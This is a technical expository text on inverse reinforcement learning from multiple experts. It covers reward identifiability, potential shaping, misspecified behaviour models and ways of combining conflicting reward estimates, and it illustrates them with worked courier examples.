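Experts with different preferences may still share constraints, just as couriers with different priorities must obey the same road signs. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) separates preferences from constraints by giving each type of expert its own preference weights while all types share a set of forbidden states. The method uses EM to group the demonstrations by expert type and fit the weights. For each state that no expert visited, it then calculates how much more probable all the demonstrations would be if that state were forbidden. It adds the state with the largest gain to the forbidden set and repeats this until the gain falls below a threshold.

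Suppose couriers can choose among four equally attractive routes, but use only three of them in 20 trips. Each trip has a probability of 1/4 if all four routes are allowed and 1/3 if the unused route is forbidden, so forbidding it makes the 20 trips together about 315 times as probable. But the couriers would behave the same way if they all disliked that route. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the learner treats places that the experts merely disliked as forbidden.

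The experiments used a small grid with impassable water, one expert who preferred grass and another who preferred rocks. From 20 unlabelled demonstrations, the learner recovered the direction of the main preferences and identified the water as impassable, but it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no demonstration had entered them. The mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of expert.

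Modelling two types contributed little to that improvement. When Shah and colleagues ran their method with one type on 50 sets of demonstrations, the average error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two types. In both cases, the error varied by more than 0.03 between sets. The method also requires the designer to set the number of types, and it cannot represent a rule that people usually follow but sometimes break, such as a speed limit.

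*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead assume that people agree on what each value means but not on how important it is. For example, couriers might agree on which deliveries were safe but disagree about how much speed to give up for safety. The methods produce one shared meaning for each value, several sets of priorities, and a record of which set each person belongs to.

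### Experts who are almost alike

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) assumes that there is one true reward and that each expert acts on a slightly different version of it. As in IRLEED, each expert's weights deviate from the true ones. The deviations are drawn independently from the same distribution. Unlike IRLEED's experts, these experts make no random errors and behave optimally for their own weights. Noothigattu and colleagues compare this with the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people share moral rules, as speakers share a grammar, but apply them imperfectly.

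Their benchmark is to pick one expert at random and do what that expert does. They prove that methods such as maximum entropy inference, which reproduce the experts' average feature totals, do about as well as this benchmark under the true reward. This is because two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, it takes about 266,000 experts to guarantee a result within 1 unit of the benchmark, where the highest possible value is about 32. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In Noothigattu and colleagues' simulations, 50 demonstrations of 30 steps gave nearly the same results as the benchmark.

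The benchmark is close to optimal when the experts' weights deviate little from the true weights. Each expert's policy is the best one for that expert's own weights, so under the true weights it loses at most the deviation multiplied by the difference in feature totals between it and the optimal policy. If the deviations are normal with standard deviation σ and there are d features, the average loss is at most proportional to d × σ. Adding experts does not reduce this loss, because the average of many imperfect policies is still imperfect. In a simulated sailing task, the benchmark's reward fell from 14.3 to 9.8 as σ rose from 0.5 to 1.

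Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can beat the benchmark, even with unlimited data. Suppose the couriers have three routes:

| Route | Safety | Speed | Value if both true weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Main road | −0.25 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Side street | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The side street is best under the true weights, but if each courier's weights deviate from them with a standard deviation of 1, only about 13% of couriers choose it. Anyone who cares at least 25% more about one feature than the other prefers another route. A learner that copied the most popular choice would therefore choose wrongly.

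Lowering the two negative scores makes the side street more popular, until a third of the couriers choose each route. Noothigattu and colleagues then add more features, so that a different set of true weights makes another route best but still divides the couriers equally. We therefore can't tell which route is best from the couriers' choices, however many couriers we observe.

In other cases, the learner can do better than the benchmark. For problems with a single decision, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the true weights that would produce the observed share of experts making each choice. In simulations with 500 experts and options like those in the table, this method nearly always found the best option, even when most experts had chosen something else. It failed mainly when the negative scores were very close to zero, so that almost nobody chose the best option, or when the deviations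 were very large. The method requires knowing that the deviations are normally distributed and equally large for every feature. Noothigattu and colleagues have no equivalent method for problems with several steps.

### Several rewards and one decision

The like-minded model estimates a single reward, but the hierarchical and clustering models return a reward for each expert or type, or a distribution over rewards, and do not specify which to act on. This is not a problem when the learner acts for one person at a time. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf judged each policy by the reward of its own task, and Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' learner drove for one driver. But a firm that wants a single delivery robot to serve all its couriers needs a rule for choosing among their rewards or combining them. Kim and colleagues explicitly leave open how to combine individual principles and group norms into a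 decision.

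## How far more experts narrow down the reward

Whether a model infers one reward for all experts or a separate reward for each, it relies on behaviour to tell the candidates apart. More demonstrations reduce random error, but they cannot separate two reward functions that predict the same choices. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out or leave only harmless alternatives. To isolate this problem, we assume for now that the learner's model of behaviour is correct, that all experts share one reward function, and that the learner has unlimited demonstrations from each expert.

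Unlimited data would resolve some ambiguities that remain after a few mornings of observation. The commuter who walked to work might have liked the park or hated the bus stop. If her α is 1, she walks on 71% of mornings in the first case and 58% in the second, so a long enough recording would distinguish the two explanations.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how far different kinds of data determine a reward. Three changes to a reward function matter here:

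- Adding a constant to every reward. This is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the task can end, a bonus for every step may make it worth dragging out.
- Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which has the same effect on choices as multiplying α.
- Potential shaping. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the new reward is R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor.

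Shaping adds reward when the expert enters a state with a high potential and subtracts it on the next step. Over a whole trajectory these changes cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, so every Q-value in state s falls by Φ(s). The differences between actions stay the same, so the choice probabilities do too. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

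A learner that knows α can rule out rescaled versions of the reward, but not versions that differ by a constant or by shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that if α is known and rewards depend only on the state and the action, the expert's policy determines the reward up to shaping. A perfect expert's policy leaves much more ambiguity, because the expert makes no mistakes that would reveal more about the reward.

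*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains the remaining ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is a property of the model, not a weakness of any particular algorithm.

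### A courier with two places to wait

Suppose a courier waits for jobs either at the station or at the market. At each step he stays where he is or cycles to the other place. His discount factor is 0.5 and his α is 1. Under R, he gets 1 for each step he stays at the market. Shaping R with a potential of 2 at the market and 0 at the station gives R′:

| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at the station | 0 | 0 |
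| Staying at the market | 1 | 0 |
| Leaving the station for the market | 0 | 1 |
| Leaving the market for the station | 0 | −2 |

Under R the courier likes working at the market. Under R′ he has no preference between the two places, but someone pays him to set out for the market and fines him for leaving it. Under both rewards, leaving the station is better than staying by 0.5, and staying at the market is better than leaving by 1.5. So under either reward he leaves the station 62% of the time and stays at the market 82% of the time.

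Recording a thousand more couriers on the same streets, with the same discount factor, would make these two percentages more precise but would not help separate R from R′. Couriers with other known values of α would not help either, because α only multiplies the same two gaps.

### A prior that never fades

Demonstrations can raise or lower the total probability of a family of shaped rewards, but the prior fixes each reward's share of that total. Ordinarily, the prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data don't change these shares. If the learner starts out believing that R is four times as probable as R′, another reward in the same family, each demonstration multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so R will still be four times as probable after a million demonstrations.

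Gustafson's *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes the same effect in a survey of HIV infection. Of 787 blood samples, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had no recorded result. If the analyst starts with a uniform prior on the share of missing results that were positive, the posterior on that share is also uniform, whatever the data. The recorded results place the infection rate in the sample between 6.6% and 11.2%, and where it falls in that range depends on assumptions about the missing results. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the general result that the data locate a region and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

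Even a prior that looks neutral determines this choice. Suppose the learner gives the courier's four rewards independent zero-mean Gaussian priors with equal variances. With unlimited data, the posterior mean converges to −0.2 for staying at the station, 0.7 for staying at the market, −0.1 for leaving the station and −0.4 for leaving the market. The result is the same whether the true reward is R, R′ or any other shaped version, because these are the rewards closest to zero that fit the behaviour.

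Whether this matters depends on what the learner is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system built to imitate someone does not need that person's true reward, whereas a system built to find out what the person wants does. R and R′ recommend the same actions only until the courier's circumstances change:

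| Courier's circumstances | Leaves the station under R | Leaves the station under R′ | Stays at the market under R | Stays at the market under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.5, journeys always succeed | 62% | 62% | 82% | 82% |
| Discount factor 0.9, journeys always succeed | 71% | 52% | 87% | 75% |
| Discount factor 0.5, journeys succeed half the time | 58% | 66% | 79% | 84% |

A learner that chose the wrong reward would mispredict the couriers in the last two rows. But if it could watch either of them, it could find out which reward was right.

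### Experts in different circumstances

Cao and colleagues proved that two discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant, but their condition was hard to check in practice. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaced it with an equivalent condition that a computer can check before anyone collects data.

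The idea is to calculate the reward twice. One expert's behaviour gives the differences between Q-values in each state. If the learner also knew how valuable each state was to that expert, it could calculate every reward. It doesn't, so each expert contributes one unknown value per state. But two experts who share a reward function must give the same answer for every state and action, which produces a set of linear equations in the unknown values. The equations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when, with the rows for all actions a stacked on top of each other,

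rank [ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the transition matrices for action a in the two experts' environments, and I is the identity matrix. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. It can't reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the experts' behaviour. With n experts, the required rank is n|S| − 1.

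For a courier with a discount factor of 0.5 and another with 0.9, on the same streets, the matrix is:

| | First courier, station | First courier, market | Second courier, station | Second courier, market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the station | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stay at the market | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Leave the station | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Leave the market | −0.5 | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

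The first two rows have the same sum as the last two, so one row is redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3, as the condition requires (2 × 2 − 1). If both couriers had a discount factor of 0.5, the last two columns would repeat the first two and the rank would be only 2. The rank would return to 3 if both discount factors stayed at 0.5 but one courier's journeys failed half the time.

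Rolland and colleagues assume experts who get a small bonus for varying their actions, so they choose actions by an exponential rule with slightly different Q-values. The same condition applies to Ramachandran and Amir's rule, because the choice probabilities and α still determine the differences between Q-values.

The condition is either met or not, but the amount of data needed depends on how much the circumstances differ. A second courier with a discount factor of 0.51 also satisfies it. He would leave the station 62.5% of the time under R and 62.0% under R′, so random error would shrink to the size of that difference after about 10,600 of his choices there. For the courier with a discount factor of 0.9, it would take about seven choices.

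In a simulated grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray at different rates, and also from two experts who differed only in their discount factors. In both cases, the learner knew the transition probabilities and discount factors.

### Ambiguity that remains with any number of experts

Some rewards stay ambiguous however many experts the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the situation changes independently of the expert's actions and everything else in the model. For example, if a courier dislikes rain, he can't change the weather, so his dislike lowers the value of all his actions equally and never affects his choices.

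This ambiguity is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts' behaviour is enough to find the best policy in a new environment if and only if watching another expert there would not narrow down the reward further. In a grid world with wind, the reward was never identifiable, but after four experts had demonstrated under different wind patterns, a fifth did not narrow it down further. The learner could then find the best policy for other wind patterns. Transfer between environments can also work in only one direction. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where feedback from the first yields a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback from the second can yield a reward that fails in the first.

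Assumptions about the reward can replace some of the variety among experts. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 552, short of the 799 that the condition required. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), two experts determined it exactly. Economists often assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, such as a reward of zero for leaving the market. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions for new circumstances.

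Even the rank condition assumes that rewards do not depend on where a journey ends. R′ rewards the courier for setting out, whether or not he arrives. If the learner also considers rewards that depend on the destination, the courier could be rewarded on arrival instead. Shaping of that kind leaves behaviour the same on any streets, provided that the discount factor does not change, so experts on different streets could no longer rule it out. Skalse and colleagues show that, with such rewards, behaviour in one environment places no limit on the expected reward in another environment of any action whose transition probabilities differ there.

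### Bounds from suboptimal experts

Differences in skill between experts in the same environment can also help narrow down the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that observes one optimal expert and several worse ones, and knows an upper limit on how much value each worse expert loses. This is a weaker assumption than the exponential rule, because the learner doesn't need to know how the worse experts choose their actions.

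Suppose a perfect courier always goes to the market and stays there. This shows that leaving the station is at least as good as staying, but not how much better it is. A trainee always stays at the station, and the firm knows that she loses at most 1 in total discounted reward by doing so. With a discount factor of 0.5, she makes the mistake for 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted steps, so the gap between leaving and staying is at most 0.5.

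Poiani and colleagues prove that each additional expert adds limits of this kind for the actions that this expert takes and the optimal expert doesn't. An expert adds nothing if they copy the optimal one, or if their possible loss is so large that any reward would satisfy the limit. The most useful expert behaves very differently from the optimal one but does almost as well. Using worse experts also requires more data, because the learner must estimate their policies too, and this takes many more demonstrations if they choose some of their actions rarely. The limits also require an optimal expert, against whom the others' losses are measured.

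These limits narrow the gaps between Q-values, but they don't remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping. R and R′ imply the same loss for the trainee, so we can't tell them apart from her behaviour and still need an expert in different circumstances.

### Choosing where experts demonstrate

A learner that can change the environment should choose the environments that reveal most about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for cases where the environment is easy to change but an expert's time is scarce, as in a driving simulator with adjustable road conditions. The learner first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to each possible change in the reward.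 It requests the next demonstration in the environment where behaviour would respond most to changes that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain. If a change in the reward doesn't affect behaviour in an environment, no number of demonstrations there can detect it.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated problems with 20 states and ten available environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the largest loss of value across 1,000 new environments:

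| Where the learner collected the 100 demonstrations | Environments differ about equally | Some environments differ much more than others |
|---|---|---|
| In one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| In all ten environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Where it expected to learn most, after the initial round | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Where it expected to learn most, from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

When the environments differed from one another about equally, rotating through them removed more than four fifths of the loss, and selecting them carefully removed little more. Careful selection mattered more when a few environments were unlike the rest, and made no difference when all ten provided the same information.

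In a second test with 100 random mazes, the version that selected from the start needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as rotation did with 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good. However, the proven guarantees require the initial round. The simulated experts also followed the assumed choice rule, and the learner was given their reliability.

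For the courier firm, a week of recordings during roadworks may therefore narrow down the reward more than recordings of another ten couriers on the usual streets. Rolland and colleagues note that a single expert who adapts to a changing environment provides the same kind of evidence as several experts, as long as the reward stays fixed. If couriers have rewards of their own, the firm has to vary the circumstances for each courier, because comparing Ana on one set of streets with Ben on another would mix up their preferences with their surroundings. Even then, the recordings don't determine how much of each courier's reward is shared and how much is personal bias.

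## What happens when the model of behaviour is wrong

Varied circumstances help narrow down a reward only if the learner is right about how the experts choose. Real experts follow habits, plan only a few steps ahead and hold false beliefs. A model of behaviour that leaves this out is misspecified, and more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

### Certainty about the wrong reward

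Suppose a courier's true reward function is Ra, under which the canal path is better than the main road by 1. He wrongly believes that the path often floods, so he takes the main road on 60% of mornings. The path never floods, and the learner's model includes this fact but also assumes that the courier knows it. Using the exponential rule with α = 1, the model predicts that he will take the main road on 27% of mornings under Ra and on 73% under the opposite reward, Rb.

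Neither prediction is correct, but 73% is closer to 60%. Each trip along the main road shifts the log-odds by 1 towards Rb, and each trip along the canal shifts them by 1 towards Ra, so the average shift is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per morning towards Rb. If both rewards start equally likely, the probability of Rb is typically about 88% after ten mornings. After a hundred mornings, the odds in favour of Rb are typically about 485 million to one.

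In general, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predictions have the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's actual choice probabilities:

divergence of R = Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / P(a | R))

P(a) is how often the expert takes action a, and P(a | R) is how often the model predicts that action under R. The divergence is 0.24 for Ra and 0.04 for Rb, and their difference, 0.2, is the average shift. Only the ranking of the candidates matters, so the top-ranked candidate can still describe the expert badly.

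Adding candidate rewards improves the fit without correcting the mistake. If the learner allows any gap in value between the two routes, it settles on a reward under which the main road is better by 0.41, which predicts the 60% exactly but is still wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) describes the general case. With unlimited data, the learner converges on a reward that would have produced the observed behaviour if its model had been right, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is correct.

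*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering α for observations that are probably biased, so that they count for less. The paper applies this to people's comparisons of language-model outputs, where the standard approach uses one fixed α. Lowering α helps if better observations remain to determine the reward. When the courier is the only expert, an α of 0.1 just delays the mistake, because the learner reaches the same odds after 1,000 mornings instead of 100.

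A wrong choice model can also reverse an overall tendency in the data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one question, labelled a to d. People prefer b to d in 98% of comparisons, d to c in 94% and c to b in 64%. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because rewards place the answers in a single order. When a or b is compared with c or d, the log-odds favour a and b on average. But the rewards that best fit unlimited data are lower on average for a and b than for c and d.

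### Errors the learner can tolerate

Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in the model do little harm, using two standards for success with unlimited data. Under the lenient standard, the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one. A learner that uses the exponential rule meets this standard if, in every state, the expert takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the exact probabilities. The courier who fears floods does not meet this condition, because he takes the better route on only 40% of mornings.

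Under the strict standard, the inferred reward must also rank all the other policies correctly. The exponential rule can then tolerate only a wrong α. A learner that assumes perfect experts can't tolerate any error under either standard.

A wrong α is harmless for a single expert because it only rescales the rewards. With several experts, it can rescale some rewards more than others. Suppose one courier, Ana (α = 2), makes all the morning choices and another, Ben (α = 0.5), makes all the evening ones. The better route has a reward 1 higher than the alternative at both times, but the learner assumes α = 1 for both couriers. It therefore infers a difference of 2 in the morning and 0.5 in the evening. It still recommends the right routes, but it treats one wrong route in the morning as equivalent to four in the evening.

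Errors in the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that such errors can violate even the lenient standard, but presumed that a small error would have a small effect. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that a small error can have a large effect. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can be 0.5 or more. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly unrelated.

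Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only for the discount factor it was designed for. For example, a courier waits for jobs at the station or the market and gets a reward of 1 for each step he stays at the market. Shaping his reward for a discount factor of 0.5, with a potential of 1,000 at the market, doesn't change his behaviour if his discount factor is 0.5. If it is 0.51, the same shaping amounts to a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every step that ends at the market, which outweighs the reward of 1.

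This is a worst case, and a prior that favours small rewards would make a potential of 1,000 very improbable. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

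Experts who are still learning violate a different assumption, that the expert's policy stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the exponential rule describes someone who cannot optimise fully, not someone who is learning or exploring. The paper therefore adds the assumption that the expert's own estimate of the reward improves, so that its total error grows more slowly than the number of choices. If the total error after T choices is at most √T, for example, the average error is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. The expert's early poor choices then make up a smaller share of the evidence as more choices are observed.

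### Two estimates that conflict

With several experts, a wrong model often leads to conflicting estimates. Suppose one analysis estimates the weight on parcel safety as 0 and another as 10, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1. When the learner multiplies the two distributions, their precisions (1 divided by the variance) add up to 2, so the product has a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Its centre is 5, halfway between the two estimates.

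| | Centre | Standard deviation | Probability of a weight between 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0 | 1 | 0.003% |
| Second estimate | 10 | 1 | 0.003% |
| Product | 5 | 0.71 | 84% |
| Equal mixture | 5 | 5.1 | 0.003% |

The product makes the learner confident in a value that is nearly impossible under either analysis alone. The product's standard deviation would be 0.71 however far apart the estimates were, so it doesn't show that they conflict. But if both analyses were correct and independent, their estimates would differ by 10 or more only about once in 650 billion cases. A learner that checks the difference before multiplying will find that at least one of the models is almost certainly wrong.

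Linear pooling produces an equal mixture, which keeps both possibilities. Its variance is 1 + 5² = 26, so its standard deviation is 5.1. But when both analyses are right, a mixture wastes evidence. If the estimates were 0 and 0.5, the mixture would have a standard deviation of 1.03, slightly larger than that of either estimate alone, while the product's would still be 0.71.

The product and the mixture also have the same mean. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a learner that simply maximises expected reward will behave the same way with either. The mixture is better only if the learner can respond to its uncertainty, for instance by asking a question or avoiding steps it can't undo.

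### Combining rewards that conflict

Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed a method for learners that can respond in these ways. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. A method that learns from language infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from behaviour infers that she prefers cake. At least one of them is confidently wrong, but the learner doesn't know which.

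Their method starts from two finished reward functions, each a list of weights on features, and produces a distribution over rewards. Ideally, this distribution would meet four conditions:

- It includes every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case both sources got a few weights wrong.
- It includes trade-offs between those of the two sources. If one source implies that Alice wants the shortest flight ($9, 1 hour) and the other the cheapest ($1, 9 hours), some rewards should favour the flights in between ($2, 5 hours and $6, 2 hours).
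- If both sources lead to the same behaviour, so do the rewards in the distribution.
- The behaviours that the two sources recommend come up about equally often.

To generate each reward, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) first draws a random proportion b. It then simulates a set of trajectories, with a share b from an agent that pursues the first source's reward and the rest from an agent that pursues the second's. Finally, it uses maximum entropy inference to find one reward function that explains the whole set. The resulting behaviour has feature totals between those of the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this to prove that following any of these rewards is at least as good, under the true reward, as following the worse of the two sources.

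MIRD meets the last two conditions but not the first two. A variant called MIRD-IF simulates agents that take each weight from either source. It meets the first, second and fourth conditions, but only a weak version of the third, because it guarantees the shared behaviour only if every such combination of weights produces that behaviour.

A test in a simulated kitchen shows the tradeoff between MIRD and MIRD-IF. The agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. None of these steps can be reversed, so the agent avoids any that would prevent it from satisfying a plausible reward later. One source gave cake a weight of 3 and toast 0, the other gave toast 3 and cake 0, and both gave pasta 1. All of MIRD's rewards favoured cake or toast, so its agent made dough. MIRD-IF also included a reward with 0 for both cake and toast, under which pasta is best, so its agent kept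 the flour. If Alice wants cake or toast, making dough is progress and keeping the flour is an unnecessary delay. But if she wants pasta, MIRD's agent has already used up the flour needed to make it.

When both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1, every method except the product of two normal distributions led to making cake. The product had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was bad. The product formally meets the first two conditions only because a normal distribution gives every value some probability. In the example with estimates of 0 and 10, both estimates lie seven standard deviations from the product's centre.

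These tests used one small kitchen environment and mostly hand-written rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that MIRD could require too much computation to be practical in realistic environments, because each sampled reward requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Bounds instead of likelihoods

A learner can also use an upper bound on how much value each expert loses, without modelling the experts' mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* has the designer declare these bounds, and the learner keeps the reward functions compatible with all of them. Poiani and colleagues used similar bounds but also needed an optimal expert, whereas here all the experts can be suboptimal.

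Suppose 21 couriers choose between the canal path and the main road, and neither route can be better than the other by more than 1. One careful courier takes the canal path 90% of the time, and the firm declares that she loses at most 0.1. If the main road were better, she would lose 0.9 times the gap, so the main road can be better by at most 0.11. The other 20 always take the main road, and the firm declares a bound of 1 for each of them, which rules out nothing because nobody can lose more than 1.

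A likelihood with α = 1 for everyone would put the main road ahead by the full 1, because the 20 couriers would outweigh the careful one. The paper proves that enough poor experts can outweigh a careful one at any fixed α above zero.

The bounds usually allow many reward functions, and they always allow the constant one. The paper selects the one under which the average expert beats a baseline policy, such as choosing at random, by the most. This works only if the baseline really is worse than the experts. In the example, if the canal path is the better route, choosing at random is better than what 20 of the couriers do. The rule would then select a reward under which the main road is better by 0.11, so an agent trained on it would take the wrong route.

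The main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one version, each expert knew a different shortcut and ignored the others. In another, the first expert knew one shortcut, the second knew two, and so on. The table shows how much value the truly optimal policy would lose according to the inferred reward, averaged over 20 maps.

| | One expert | 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
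| Each knows one shortcut: declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one shortcut: maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last: declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last: maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

When each expert knew one shortcut, the bounds let the learner combine their knowledge, while the maximum entropy method fitted the average behaviour of experts who each missed 19 of the 20 shortcuts. But the maximum entropy method used α = 1 for every expert, so the test does not compare the bounds with methods that estimate reliability. The measure also doesn't show how well an agent would do by following the inferred reward. In the example of the 21 couriers, always taking the canal path would lose only 0.11 by this measure, even though an agent following the inferred reward would take the main road.

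A second test used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and arithmetic problems that required up to five tool calls. Each of five simulated experts could use one tool and made dummy calls for the other four. The researchers checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with at most a single wrong call. Averaged over all group sizes, the rate was 70% with declared bounds and 32% with maximum entropy. A constant reward would score 50%. With declared bounds, the rate rose from 64% with one expert to 75% with five.

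The guarantees require valid bounds. If the canal path is better by 1, the careful courier loses 0.1. If the firm declares a bound of 0.05 for her, the learner rules out every reward under which the canal path is better by more than 0.5, including the true one. Adding experts can't bring the true reward back, since each expert can only remove candidates. The error also can't be detected by checking whether any candidates remain, because the constant reward is compatible with any bound. When the bounds are unknown, the paper suggests starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data, but the designer then needs another way to recognise good performance.

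### Errors that all experts share

None of these methods can detect an error that every expert makes. Suppose the right weight on parcel safety is 5, but the firm never tells its couriers about damaged parcels. They underestimate the risk and act as if the weight were 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between couriers. Averaging over 100 couriers gives an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 0.1, which puts the right value 20 standard errors away. Recording more couriers only shrinks the standard error around 3.

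Methods that detect disagreement don't help, because the couriers agree. MIRD would preserve their shared behaviour, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge is a problem when both sources agree on something undesirable. Models with a separate bias for each expert place the shared reward at the centre of the group, so they would treat 3 as correct. Declared bounds are safe only if whoever sets them allows for the shared error.

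Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that people deviate from rationality in systematic ways. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. To correct for this bias, a learner would need information on how strong it is for each product and each person.

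### Preferences or irrationality

The obvious remedy is to infer the experts' biases from their behaviour, along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone is not enough for this. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy. If a courier always takes the main road, there are at least three explanations:

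| Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|
| The main road is better | Takes the best route |
| The canal path is better | Takes the worst route |
| Both routes are equally good | Takes the main road regardless of the reward |

All three predict his behaviour perfectly. In fact, any reward function can explain any behaviour, because some planner ignores the reward and produces what the learner observed. In the previous section, watching experts in new circumstances could resolve much of the ambiguity, but only because the learner knew how they planned. Here the learner doesn't know this, so it can explain each new observation by changing the planner. More experts don't help either, because the learner can reverse the shared reward and every expert's planner without changing any prediction.

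For any policy a learner follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes that policy's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any explanation of the courier's behaviour determines his policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But adding a few lines to the policy's program produces a degenerate explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever he does and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Such explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the theory that he wants the opposite of what he really wants is about as simple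 as the true one.

A realistic explanation must specify how strong each of the person's biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer than the degenerate explanations. Their evidence includes studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, which suggests that judging someone's rationality requires information beyond the behaviour itself. The proofs assume a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

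In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a reward function depends on a prior over planners p:

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p)

Using the exponential rule with a fixed α amounts to giving a single planner all the prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they determine what counts as a mistake and observation alone can't establish them.

They add that their result is "no reason for despair", because many assumptions lie between pure simplicity and the exponential rule. People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that a learner could adopt.

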